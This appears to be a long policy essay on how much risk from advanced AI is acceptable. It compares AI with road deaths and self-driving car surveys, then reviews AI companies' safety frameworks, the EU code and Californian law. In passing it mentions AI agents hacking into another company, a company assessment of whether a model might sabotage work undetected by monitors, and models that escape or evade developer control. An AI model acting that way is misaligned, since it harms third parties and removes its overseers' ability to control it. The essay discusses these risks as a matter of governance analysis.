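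Past tolerance of a risk also doesn't make it morally acceptable. A country may have tolerated dangerous mines for a century because miners had no vote, which is no reason to use the mines' death rate as a standard. Fischhoff proposes a stricter test than historical averages, under which a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Total deaths and income can't show whether a technology passes, because they don't show who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. A power station that supplies a distant city might look acceptable on Starr's graph but fail Fischhoff's test because people in the nearest village bear the risk without getting the electricity.

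Fischhoff's test is hard to apply in full because many technologies expose almost everyone on Earth to some risk. He admits that nobody could interview them all for long enough to get informed answers, and would settle for general guidance from samples of citizens who have had the trade-offs explained to them.

Such interviews could also improve on using revealed preferences alone. A regulator could take the death rate from an existing activity as a first guess, then tell people what the risk is, who bears it and what it would cost to reduce, and ask whether they still accept it. If half said the risk should be lower, as in 1978, the regulator would have good reason to set the limit below the level people currently live with.

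## Does the risk people accept by driving carry over to advanced AI?

Driving is an obvious source for a first guess at an acceptable risk, because most people travel by road and governments count the deaths. An American has a yearly chance of dying on the road of about 1 in 10,000, and runs that risk for ordinary benefits such as getting to work, buying food and seeing friends. Voters could demand much lower speed limits, but mostly don't. Advanced AI may bring far larger benefits, including cures for diseases that kill many more people than cars do. One can therefore argue that anyone who is content to drive should accept AI that exposes each person to the same yearly risk.

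The argument has a precedent in HSE's upper limit on risk to people living near a nuclear plant, which is close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. AI's benefits might also save enough lives to offset the risk. If everyone on Earth bore an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, AI would kill an average of 800,000 people a year. Medical advances from AI would save as many if they prevented 1.3% of the roughly 62 million deaths each year.

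### How dangerous the roads are

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is roughly right for the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Science Norway's *How did the USA go from being a pioneer in road safety* gives this as a rate of about 11 deaths per 100,000 people. European roads are much safer, according to the European Commission's *EU road fatalities decrease by 2.2% in 2024* (2026). The transport research company TRL (2026) reports 1,538 deaths in 2025 in Great Britain, which has a population of about 67 million.

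| Place and year | Road deaths per million people | Yearly chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | about 110 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Romania, 2024 | 78 | 1 in 13,000 |
| EU average, 2024 | 44 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Great Britain, 2025 | about 23 | 1 in 44,000 |
| Sweden, 2024 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |

A regulator who copied the American rate would therefore allow more than five times the risk of one who copied the Swedish rate. Americans probably don't care five times less about dying, and part of the gap exists because they drive further. American roads are almost five times as deadly as British ones per person, but a little under three times as deadly per mile.

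Governments also don't treat these rates as acceptable, so in HSE's terms the risk on the road is tolerable at most. The EU aims to halve its road deaths between 2019 and 2030, although its average death rate is already less than half the American rate.

### Comparing a driver with someone exposed to AI

Drivers choose to drive, and people can choose whether to use a chatbot, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that someone engineered with an AI model's help. Starr's thousandfold gap between the voluntary and involuntary risks people accept is too unreliable to use here, but lowering the threshold somewhat for risks people don't choose, as HSE does, seems right.

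Drivers also control much of their own risk. *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (European Transport Safety Council, 2026) attributes 39 of Slovenia's 92 road deaths in 2025 to excessive speed, and reports that about a third of the deaths involved drivers who had taken alcohol or drugs. Someone who drives slowly and sober can therefore expect a risk below the national average, so the average overstates the risk that person has accepted. A citizen worried about AI has no comparable way to reduce their own risk.

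Driving and AI differ even more in how well the odds are known. Britain's provisional count of road deaths for 2025 was 1,556 and the final count was 1,538, a difference of about 1%. For AI, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, whose estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The audience at the event, held at Harvard, gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, though people who attend a talk on the subject are not typical. With estimates this far apart, a company could not show that its model's risk was close to 1 in 10,000, so comparing that figure with the risk of driving is of little practical use.

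The benefits of driving go mostly to people who also run the risk. The benefits of AI may be spread widely too, if it produces cheap medicines. But shareholders and heavy users would gain much more than a farmer without internet access, who would be just as likely to die in a catastrophe.

Many drivers have no good alternative, so their driving is weaker evidence that they accept the risk. Individuals have even less choice about AI, but society can delay an AI system to make it safer. A year's delay loses a year of benefits, but the system will be safer when it arrives if researchers use the time well, whereas someone who gives up driving for a year loses a year of trips and faces the same risk on returning to the road.

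### Pedestrians and children

Driving also does badly on some of these tests, because it kills people who aren't driving. What Car?'s *Four road deaths a day in 2024* (2025) reports that 409 of the 1,602 people killed on British roads in 2024 were pedestrians. EUbusiness' *EU road fatalities drop 3% in 2024* reports that pedestrians make up 18% of road deaths in the EU and cyclists 10%. Children have even less choice about the risk. UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy* reports that 2,432 children under 16 were killed or seriously injured in Great Britain in 2025.

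A supporter of the driving argument could argue that this supports their case. If society lets motorists endanger children on their way to school, it apparently accepts that some people may impose deadly risks on others, and AI companies ask only for the same permission.

One reply is that pedestrians face a much lower risk than the 1 in 10,000 that Americans face from traffic in total. In Britain, 409 pedestrian deaths among 67 million people is a yearly chance of about 1 in 165,000. This is a better comparison because most people exposed to an AI catastrophe would be bystanders. Even this comparison makes the risk from AI look more acceptable than it should, because most pedestrians also use cars or buses and benefit from the traffic that endangers them.

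Societies also set conditions on motorists for imposing this risk. Drivers need a licence and usually insurance, and the courts can punish them for killing someone. France created a specific offence of vehicular homicide in 2025, and Belgium was due to start work on a similar law in September 2026. An AI company that wants to be treated like a motorist would have to accept comparable duties, although insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

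### Learning from past losses

Governments also keep trying to reduce road risk. American road deaths rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021, then fell year on year for 15 quarters in a row. ETSC calculates that EU countries had over 31,000 fewer road deaths between 2016 and 2025 than they would have had if deaths had stayed at the 2015 level. Belgium cut its deaths by 42% in that decade, and its recent measures include wider 30 km/h zones, more separate cycle paths and tougher penalties. Lithuania stepped up its checks on drivers, and its drink-driving deaths fell from 20 in 2020 to 10 in 2024.

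The correction is imperfect, since no country in ETSC's comparison halved its road deaths over the decade. But people who tolerate this year's death rate can reasonably expect a lower one later, and they accept both that rate and a system that responds to deaths.

AI optimists expect the same process to work for AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, they point out that earlier predictions of doom, such as those about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, mostly failed because people fixed problems as they emerged. This is plausible for limited harms. After about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026, OpenAI promised to strengthen its monitoring and temporarily paused training a powerful version. The driving comparison therefore has some force for AI systems that cause occasional accidents, which could become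 safer much as cars did, but it has much less force for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

### A risk that everyone shares

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of eight billion people means an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The same average could come from separate deaths, as on the roads, or from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone dies together. In the second case, the chance that everyone dies within a century is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

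| | Separate deaths | One event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly chance of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average deaths per year | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 800,000 | none |
| Chance that nobody is left after a century | practically none | about 1% |

The case for treating the two risks alike is serious. Each person has the same chance of dying either way, and if all eight billion people would accept that risk for themselves in return for the benefits, it is hard to see on whose behalf a regulator would refuse. The shared risk also has some advantages. Separate deaths would leave hundreds of thousands of families grieving every year, while the shared risk would most likely kill nobody all century. The shared risk is also equal, since nobody survives at someone else's expense.

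But this argument assumes that people care only about their own chance of dying. A mother's willingness to drive to work shows only what risk she accepts when her children would survive her, and the roofer's extra pay has the same limit. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy everything people hope to leave behind and, if future generations count, the lives they would have had.

*The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes a related comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, but predicted that most people would disagree. Someone who agrees with Parfit has to set a much stricter limit for the shared event than for separate deaths, while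 someone who counts only deaths can set the same limit for both.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives great weight to the expected number of deaths but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. This worry is weaker for a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. People wear seat belts and governments redesign junctions because of risks of about that size, so anyone who relies on the driving comparison can hardly dismiss the same probability as too small to act on.

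Regulators that set a separate limit for societal risk would treat driving and advanced AI differently. For an event that kills eight billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is about eight million times higher than the loosest limit obtained by extending other industries' F/N lines.

### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Self-driving cars offer a more direct test, because the activity stays the same and only the driver changes. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. They told one group about traffic with human drivers and another about a future with self-driving cars. Everyone then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

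Without asking people directly how much safer self-driving cars should be, the researchers inferred it by comparing the risks that the same share of each group would accept. Half of the group asked about human drivers accepted a risk of about 2.1 deaths per million people a year, while half of the group asked about self-driving cars accepted only 0.5 per million, about a quarter as much. Over the whole range, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe.

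According to Insurance Journal (2018), the researchers concluded from this that a self-driving car less safe than human drivers would be unacceptable, while one four to five times as safe, which would prevent 75–80% of traffic deaths, would be tolerable. The risk would become broadly acceptable only at a hundredth of today's level, similar to that of trains and airlines. ASIS International's *Risks of the new ride* puts the tolerable level for self-driving cars at three to five road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with an estimated 17.4 worldwide. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers cautioned that a single survey was "not conclusive".

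*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, a follow-up by Liu, Wang and Vincent, added 549 people in South Korea. For fatal accidents, the Korean participants wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe on average, and the Chinese participants 4.7 times. For accidents that only damaged property, both groups wanted them to be 3.5 times as safe. Only the Korean answers are independent evidence, because the Chinese answers came from the earlier survey.

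The follow-up also undermines the idea that people accept the present risk of driving. Half of the Korean participants accepted human drivers only if the risk was 1 in 100,000 a year or less, but the actual risk in South Korea was about eight times higher. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times higher than what half of the participants accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that people tolerate more danger than they say is acceptable because they want the benefits of cars.

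A defender of revealed preferences could reply that the questions made the risk look worse than it feels in daily life. Participants read accident statistics, judged deaths with no particular journey in mind, and gave up nothing by choosing a strict answer. Someone who finds a risk "hard to accept" may still accept it. These fair objections make the absolute risk levels less reliable than the ratio between the levels for the two kinds of car, since both groups answered under the same conditions.

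The table below shows what would happen if a regulator took each of these figures as the limit on every person's risk from AI.

| Figure taken from the roads | Yearly chance of death | Average deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American road deaths | 1 in 9,000 | 880,000 |
| Swedish road deaths | 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Human drivers, level half of Koreans accept | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
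| British pedestrian deaths | 1 in 165,000 | 49,000 |
| Self-driving cars, level half of Koreans accept | 1 in 450,000 | 18,000 |
| Self-driving cars, level half of Chinese participants accept | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |

Every figure in the table comes from road travel, but the highest is more than 200 times the lowest. Anyone who sets the threshold at "the risk people accept by driving" therefore still has to choose from a wide range of figures.

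### Why people ask more of a machine

In another study in the same paper, 292 Chinese students imagined taking a taxi. Some imagined a human driver, and others imagined a self-driving car with the average safety record of all human drivers. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, although it was equally safe. Lower trust in the car explained the difference, but greater fear of it did not.

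If trust is the main reason, the demand for extra safety may fade as self-driving cars build up a good record. But the students may also have doubted that a new machine would perform as promised. That doubt is sensible, and even more so for advanced AI, whose makers can't point to years of accident statistics.

Some policy researchers think regulators should allow self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. If cars twice as safe could replace every car in the United States at once, they would prevent about 18,000 deaths a year, and those deaths would continue while a regulator waited for cars four times as safe. Liu and colleagues answer that cars allowed this early would still cause many accidents, and that public anger could put people off using them, which would lead to more deaths in the long run. Both arguments depend on predictions about how the public would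 react.

These studies concern a machine that replaces a danger people already face. Even when the machine would reduce deaths overall, people want a large improvement before they accept it. Some uses of AI are similar, such as a system that takes over diagnosis from doctors who make mistakes. But the threat of an AI-assisted pandemic or an escaped AI system adds to existing dangers. People who reject a self-driving car that is only as safe as a human driver would probably be at least as reluctant to accept a new risk of the same size, unless they expected a great deal in return.

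### What chance of catastrophe would the public accept?

Beth Barnes, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, told 80,000 Hours she would expect the world to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is "not worth imposing a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes her as adding that an AI catastrophe might be the highest mortality risk a young, healthy person faces in the next few years. A 1% chance of dying this way over five years is about 1 in 500 a year, or 18 times the average American's risk of dying on the road.

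She is predicting what people would say. The word "sooner" matters because she is comparing having AI now with having it later. Someone could agree with her and still accept a 1% risk if the only alternative were never having AI.

The polls described here measure other things. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

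People's failure to act on a danger is poor evidence that they consent to it, so we can't conclude that this quarter accepts the risk. Some of them may feel that they can't do anything about it, and others may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, messages about extinction mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most.

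The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer. Participants rated the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, "that in the next decade or two AI leads to human extinction". They also rated how serious extinction would be for society, and chose whether to speed up AI progress, keep its current pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants to slow down presumably finds 5% too high. But the answers don't show whether that person would accept a risk of 1% or only 1 in a million.

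In Kruger's informal web vote, *Should we build ASI*, visitors choose whether to accept a gamble on superintelligence. It would have a 90% chance of creating a utopia, with all diseases cured and enormous wealth for everyone, and a 10% chance of killing every human being. The question describes the gamble clearly, but it offers only one probability and no option to wait for a safer version. Anyone who finds the page can vote, so even a lopsided result would be weak evidence of public opinion.

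A few people have said how much risk from advanced AI they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. A reader of Häggström's blog disputed Häggström's view that most people would reject even a 1% risk, and said they would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. These answers show that Barnes's view isn't unanimous, but two people aren't a representative sample of the world's population.

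Critics of Barnes's view also argue that people would accept more risk if a survey described the benefits too, and that survey answers often differ from behaviour. Many people tell pollsters they distrust genetically modified food and then eat it. But the comparison with food is weak, because shoppers can eat it for years, notice no harm and change their minds, while people voting on whether to risk extinction would have no such experience. The surveys on cars give Barnes some indirect support, since half of the Korean respondents wouldn't readily accept even a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death from human drivers. She is probably right about a 1% risk taken only to get AI sooner, but nobody should use her prediction as data.

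A better survey could borrow the method used for self-driving cars. Researchers would randomly divide a representative sample into groups and ask each group whether it would accept a different chance of extinction from advanced AI, from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10. All the groups would read the same description of the benefits and the same alternative, such as getting those benefits ten years later at a much lower risk. The share of people who accept the risk in each group would show where support falls below half. The stated chance would have to cover all releases over a period, since 35 releases with a 2% chance of extinction each would more likely than not end in extinction.

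Even then, a regulator would have to decide how large a majority is enough, because the people who refuse would bear the same risk. Häggström discusses this problem using the medical idea of informed consent. Giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project, while anything less would expose some people to the risk without their consent. He thinks AI companies instead need democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

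### Do chatbot users accept the risk?

Starr inferred from people's driving that they accept its risks, but the same inference is weaker for the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. A person who stops driving is immediately less likely to die in a crash, but giving up a chatbot leaves them just as likely to die in an AI catastrophe, because one customer makes no noticeable difference to what companies build. Even someone who thinks AI development is far too dangerous therefore has almost no self-interested reason to give up a useful product.

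Chatbot use can show whether people accept smaller risks that fall on the user. If people keep asking a chatbot for medical advice after learning how often it makes mistakes, they probably find that risk worth taking. But their use can't show whether they accept the dangers of a future model they have never used, and it shows nothing about people who don't use AI.

### Do AI developers accept it?

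Developers are a more interesting case because some have given high estimates of the risk and kept building. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. That is more than 1 in 100 a year, nearly a hundred times the average American's risk of dying on the road. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25%.

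If these people mean what they say, they appear to tolerate a far greater risk than drivers do. Some observers doubt their sincerity. Axios notes that critics saw Hubinger's warning as fear marketing shortly before a planned public share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. According to the Los Angeles Times, some cynics think the big companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors.

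Even sincere developers may accept much less risk than their stated odds suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10% if every company keeps building and 9.9% if one of them stops. A company that continues is then accepting an increase of only 0.1 percentage points. If its staff believe they are more careful than their rivals, they may even think that stopping would increase the risk. Their choice to continue shows what they will do in a race, but they might still prefer that nobody raced.

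There is direct evidence that some of them would. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. The workforce therefore doesn't reveal a single accepted level of risk, and any measurement based on employees who stay excludes those who leave.

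Developers also receive salaries, shares and prestige that the rest of the world doesn't. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping the gap in an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. If he accelerated without asking, his willingness to jump wouldn't be evidence that they had agreed.

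## Which methods lie behind today's AI safety frameworks and laws?

AI companies' published policies are a better guide to the limits they work under than their employees' estimates of the risk, because a policy sets out in advance when the company will hold a model back. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company looks for and the safeguards it will add when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All the policies METR compared in 2024 used capability thresholds.

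None of the frameworks and laws described here states the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Several specify how bad the harm would have to be, but describe likelihood only in words such as "meaningful", "material" or "very low". Whoever applies those words has to decide what probability is acceptable, so the main method is expert judgement, mostly by company staff. Companies and lawmakers also borrow from each other and from older industries. Cost-benefit analysis and revealed preferences hardly appear.

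### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition does not include a likelihood. OpenAI says a high threshold ensures that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is a reason to set a high threshold, but it doesn't determine how high, because it would justify a threshold of 50,000 deaths as well as one of 5,000.

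OpenAI's figures don't seem to come from a cost-benefit analysis either. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $13.2 million per death, which would put 5,000 deaths at $66 billion, well short of "hundreds of billions". Dividing OpenAI's dollar figure by its number of people gives something like $100 million per person, nearly eight times the official value of a death, even though OpenAI also counts grave injuries. The figures look more like round numbers that people at the company found sensible.

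OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale or at that cost with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because the danger must be measurable, one that is hard to test can go without a threshold. OpenAI sets none for nuclear weapons, partly because fully studying the subject requires classified information. It also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it doesn't fit the criteria and needs society-wide solutions.

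Each of the three remaining dangers has two capability thresholds. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens an unprecedented one.

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
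| Cyberattacks | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful weaknesses | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI that improves AI | works like a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | does research better than any human scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

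OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

The framework describes in words how each threshold relates to severe harm. At the High level for biology, for example, more novices could attack with known biological agents, so attacks would become more likely and more frequent. Without a numerical risk model, nobody can tell whether the biological threshold tolerates more harm than the cyberattack threshold. Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to allow this comparison.

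The fivefold speed-up is a rare exact number, but it measures the pace of research. OpenAI argues that new dangers could emerge faster than the company can find and control them. This justifies some limit on speed, but it would support a threefold or tenfold limit equally well.

### Who decides that a risk is small enough?

Once a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether they do. Its members look at how capable the model is, how it might cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and what dangerous models other companies have already released. They may also consult outside experts. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

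This is expert judgement without most of the protections of a formal panel. The members work for the company that wants to release the model, and OpenAI does not promise to publish how much they disagreed. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", because it generally doesn't state how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Suppose one filter has blocked 99% of attacks in a week of testing by staff, and another 99% in a year of attempts by skilled outsiders. The second result is much better evidence, but the framework doesn't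 specify whether the first is enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, though it described the older framework as still the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the new document, OpenAI undertakes to estimate both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it takes both into account when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But it doesn't state what combination of the two it would accept, so an outsider who saw the estimates still couldn't predict the decision.

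The most definite rule in this document is a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does. However, the margin only determines when extra safeguards are needed, and the advisory group still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

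### What happened when a model became "Critical"

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

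Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to cross the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. The framework lets OpenAI specify what those safeguards must achieve, so the company sets its own conditions for continuing after it has to halt. In November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The old levels were therefore still in use three months after the announced rewrite. They determine how carefully OpenAI must handle a model, but a Critical rating does not itself forbid release.

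Some of the rules that OpenAI added in August resemble rules in older industries. It designed its new network controls so that a single breach would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet. Aviation similarly requires that no single failed part can bring down an aircraft. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious type of alarm is false. Neither rule requires staff to estimate a probability, so they can check whether they have followed it.

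OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A cost-benefit analysis would compare this with the harm the monitoring prevents. OpenAI gave no figure for that harm, so there is no way to tell whether 20% is too much, too little or grossly disproportionate.

In September, OpenAI borrowed further from other industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, since AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

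British nuclear operators also write safety cases, but they submit them to a regulator that has published limits on the risk of death. If OpenAI writes safety cases without such a regulator or limits, it will have to explain its reasoning more fully, but it will still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's "very low" risk

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies heavily on risk reports. The company uses these reports to describe the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it has in place, and to assess the overall risk, usually in words.

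A 2025 pilot report shows how Anthropic reaches such an assessment. It assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. Staff argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, that it could do little serious harm without being noticed, and that monitoring would probably catch an attempt. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

Readers can criticize each step of the reasoning, which is an advantage over a verdict given without reasons. But "very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. For a disaster that kills a million people, that is the difference between 1,000 expected deaths and 0.1. If Anthropic changed "very low" to "low", readers would know that it thinks the danger has grown, but not whether the danger has doubled or increased a hundredfold.

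A verbal scale can still work if the company defines it. Anthropic could publish a range for each word, for example 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for "low", and ask several assessors to choose a range independently. The result would be rough, but others could compare it with the limits on dams or nuclear plants. If Anthropic thinks its estimates are too uncertain for numbers, that is a good reason to use wide ranges, since describing the risk in words doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

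### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that DeepMind's framework has a similar basic structure to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if its help could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, for example from $1 million to $100,000. Testers can estimate such a saving, but its effect on risk depends on what was holding attackers back. A tenfold saving might lead to ten times as many attacks if the obstacle was money, but hardly any more if it was fear of prison.

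Google also sets an "early warning" threshold below the critical one, to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed it in the spring of 2025, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Google reported the result, warned that a revised model might reach the critical level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues credit Google for publishing the warning but find it "chilling" that one company alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next.

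Meta's 2025 framework started from outcomes. Meta's staff described catastrophic scenarios and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out. If so, Meta would stop developing the model. If the model helped significantly but did not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would not release it. Because of the word "uniquely", a model could give an attacker everything he needs and still not meet the test if he could get the same help elsewhere.

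The companies have also copied from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own five criteria and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's. Similar thresholds at several companies are therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are right. The same applies to the popularity of the one-in-a-million threshold among longer-established regulators.

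*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of twelve companies, found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. The low scores reflect the graders' own view of what a framework should contain, but the gap between 54% and the median shows that most companies could improve a great deal just by copying their rivals' better rules.

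### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and contains the closest thing EU rules have to a risk threshold for them. Before a company goes ahead with a model, it must determine that the risks are acceptable and justify how it decided this.

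A company usually starts by defining a series of measurable tiers for each major danger, based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

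The code requires each company to follow a process for setting limits but lets it choose the limits themselves. A company could justify its tiers with any of the four methods, and two companies could comply fully while accepting very different risks. This flexibility was probably unavoidable in 2025, when nobody had reliable estimates. The EU's AI Office can question a justification it finds weak, but it has no published number to hold a company to.

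OpenAI, for example, has used this freedom to set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in its governance framework, though it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no settled tiers for manipulation of the public, because it thinks it can handle that danger better by monitoring how people use a model after release.

The top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Astra crossed that threshold, so it would seem to have reached the highest tier. Because the code requires a tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier or use another kind of criterion. Under this rule, a company always has a higher tier to serve as a warning, but the top tier moves up as models improve, unlike a fixed limit on risk.

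### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have set numerical thresholds for severity. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers "catastrophic" risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

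The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, but it doesn't forbid them from imposing the risks. The figure of 50 people therefore marks where the duty to plan begins, and a company can comply while accepting a considerable chance that more than 50 people die. A risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count, which sets a minimum likelihood in words, but the law sets no maximum likelihood that a company may accept.

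The numbers changed as lawmakers negotiated. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. Drafts of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, but the final version lowered it to 50. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, also used 100 people and would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments removed the ban and adopted California's figures.

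The table divides the money in each definition by the number of people, to show how each one weighs property against lives.

| Definition | People killed or seriously hurt | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bill of June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |

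The two state figures are on either side of the $13.2 million used for American transport, so they are roughly consistent with how the government values lives elsewhere. This doesn't show that lawmakers calculated them. A billion is a natural round number, and neither law gives a reason for drawing the line at 50 people instead of 20 or 200. New York's change to 50 is easier to explain, because its governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted a common standard with California. A shared limit saves companies from having to plan for two definitions, but it doesn't show whether California chose well.

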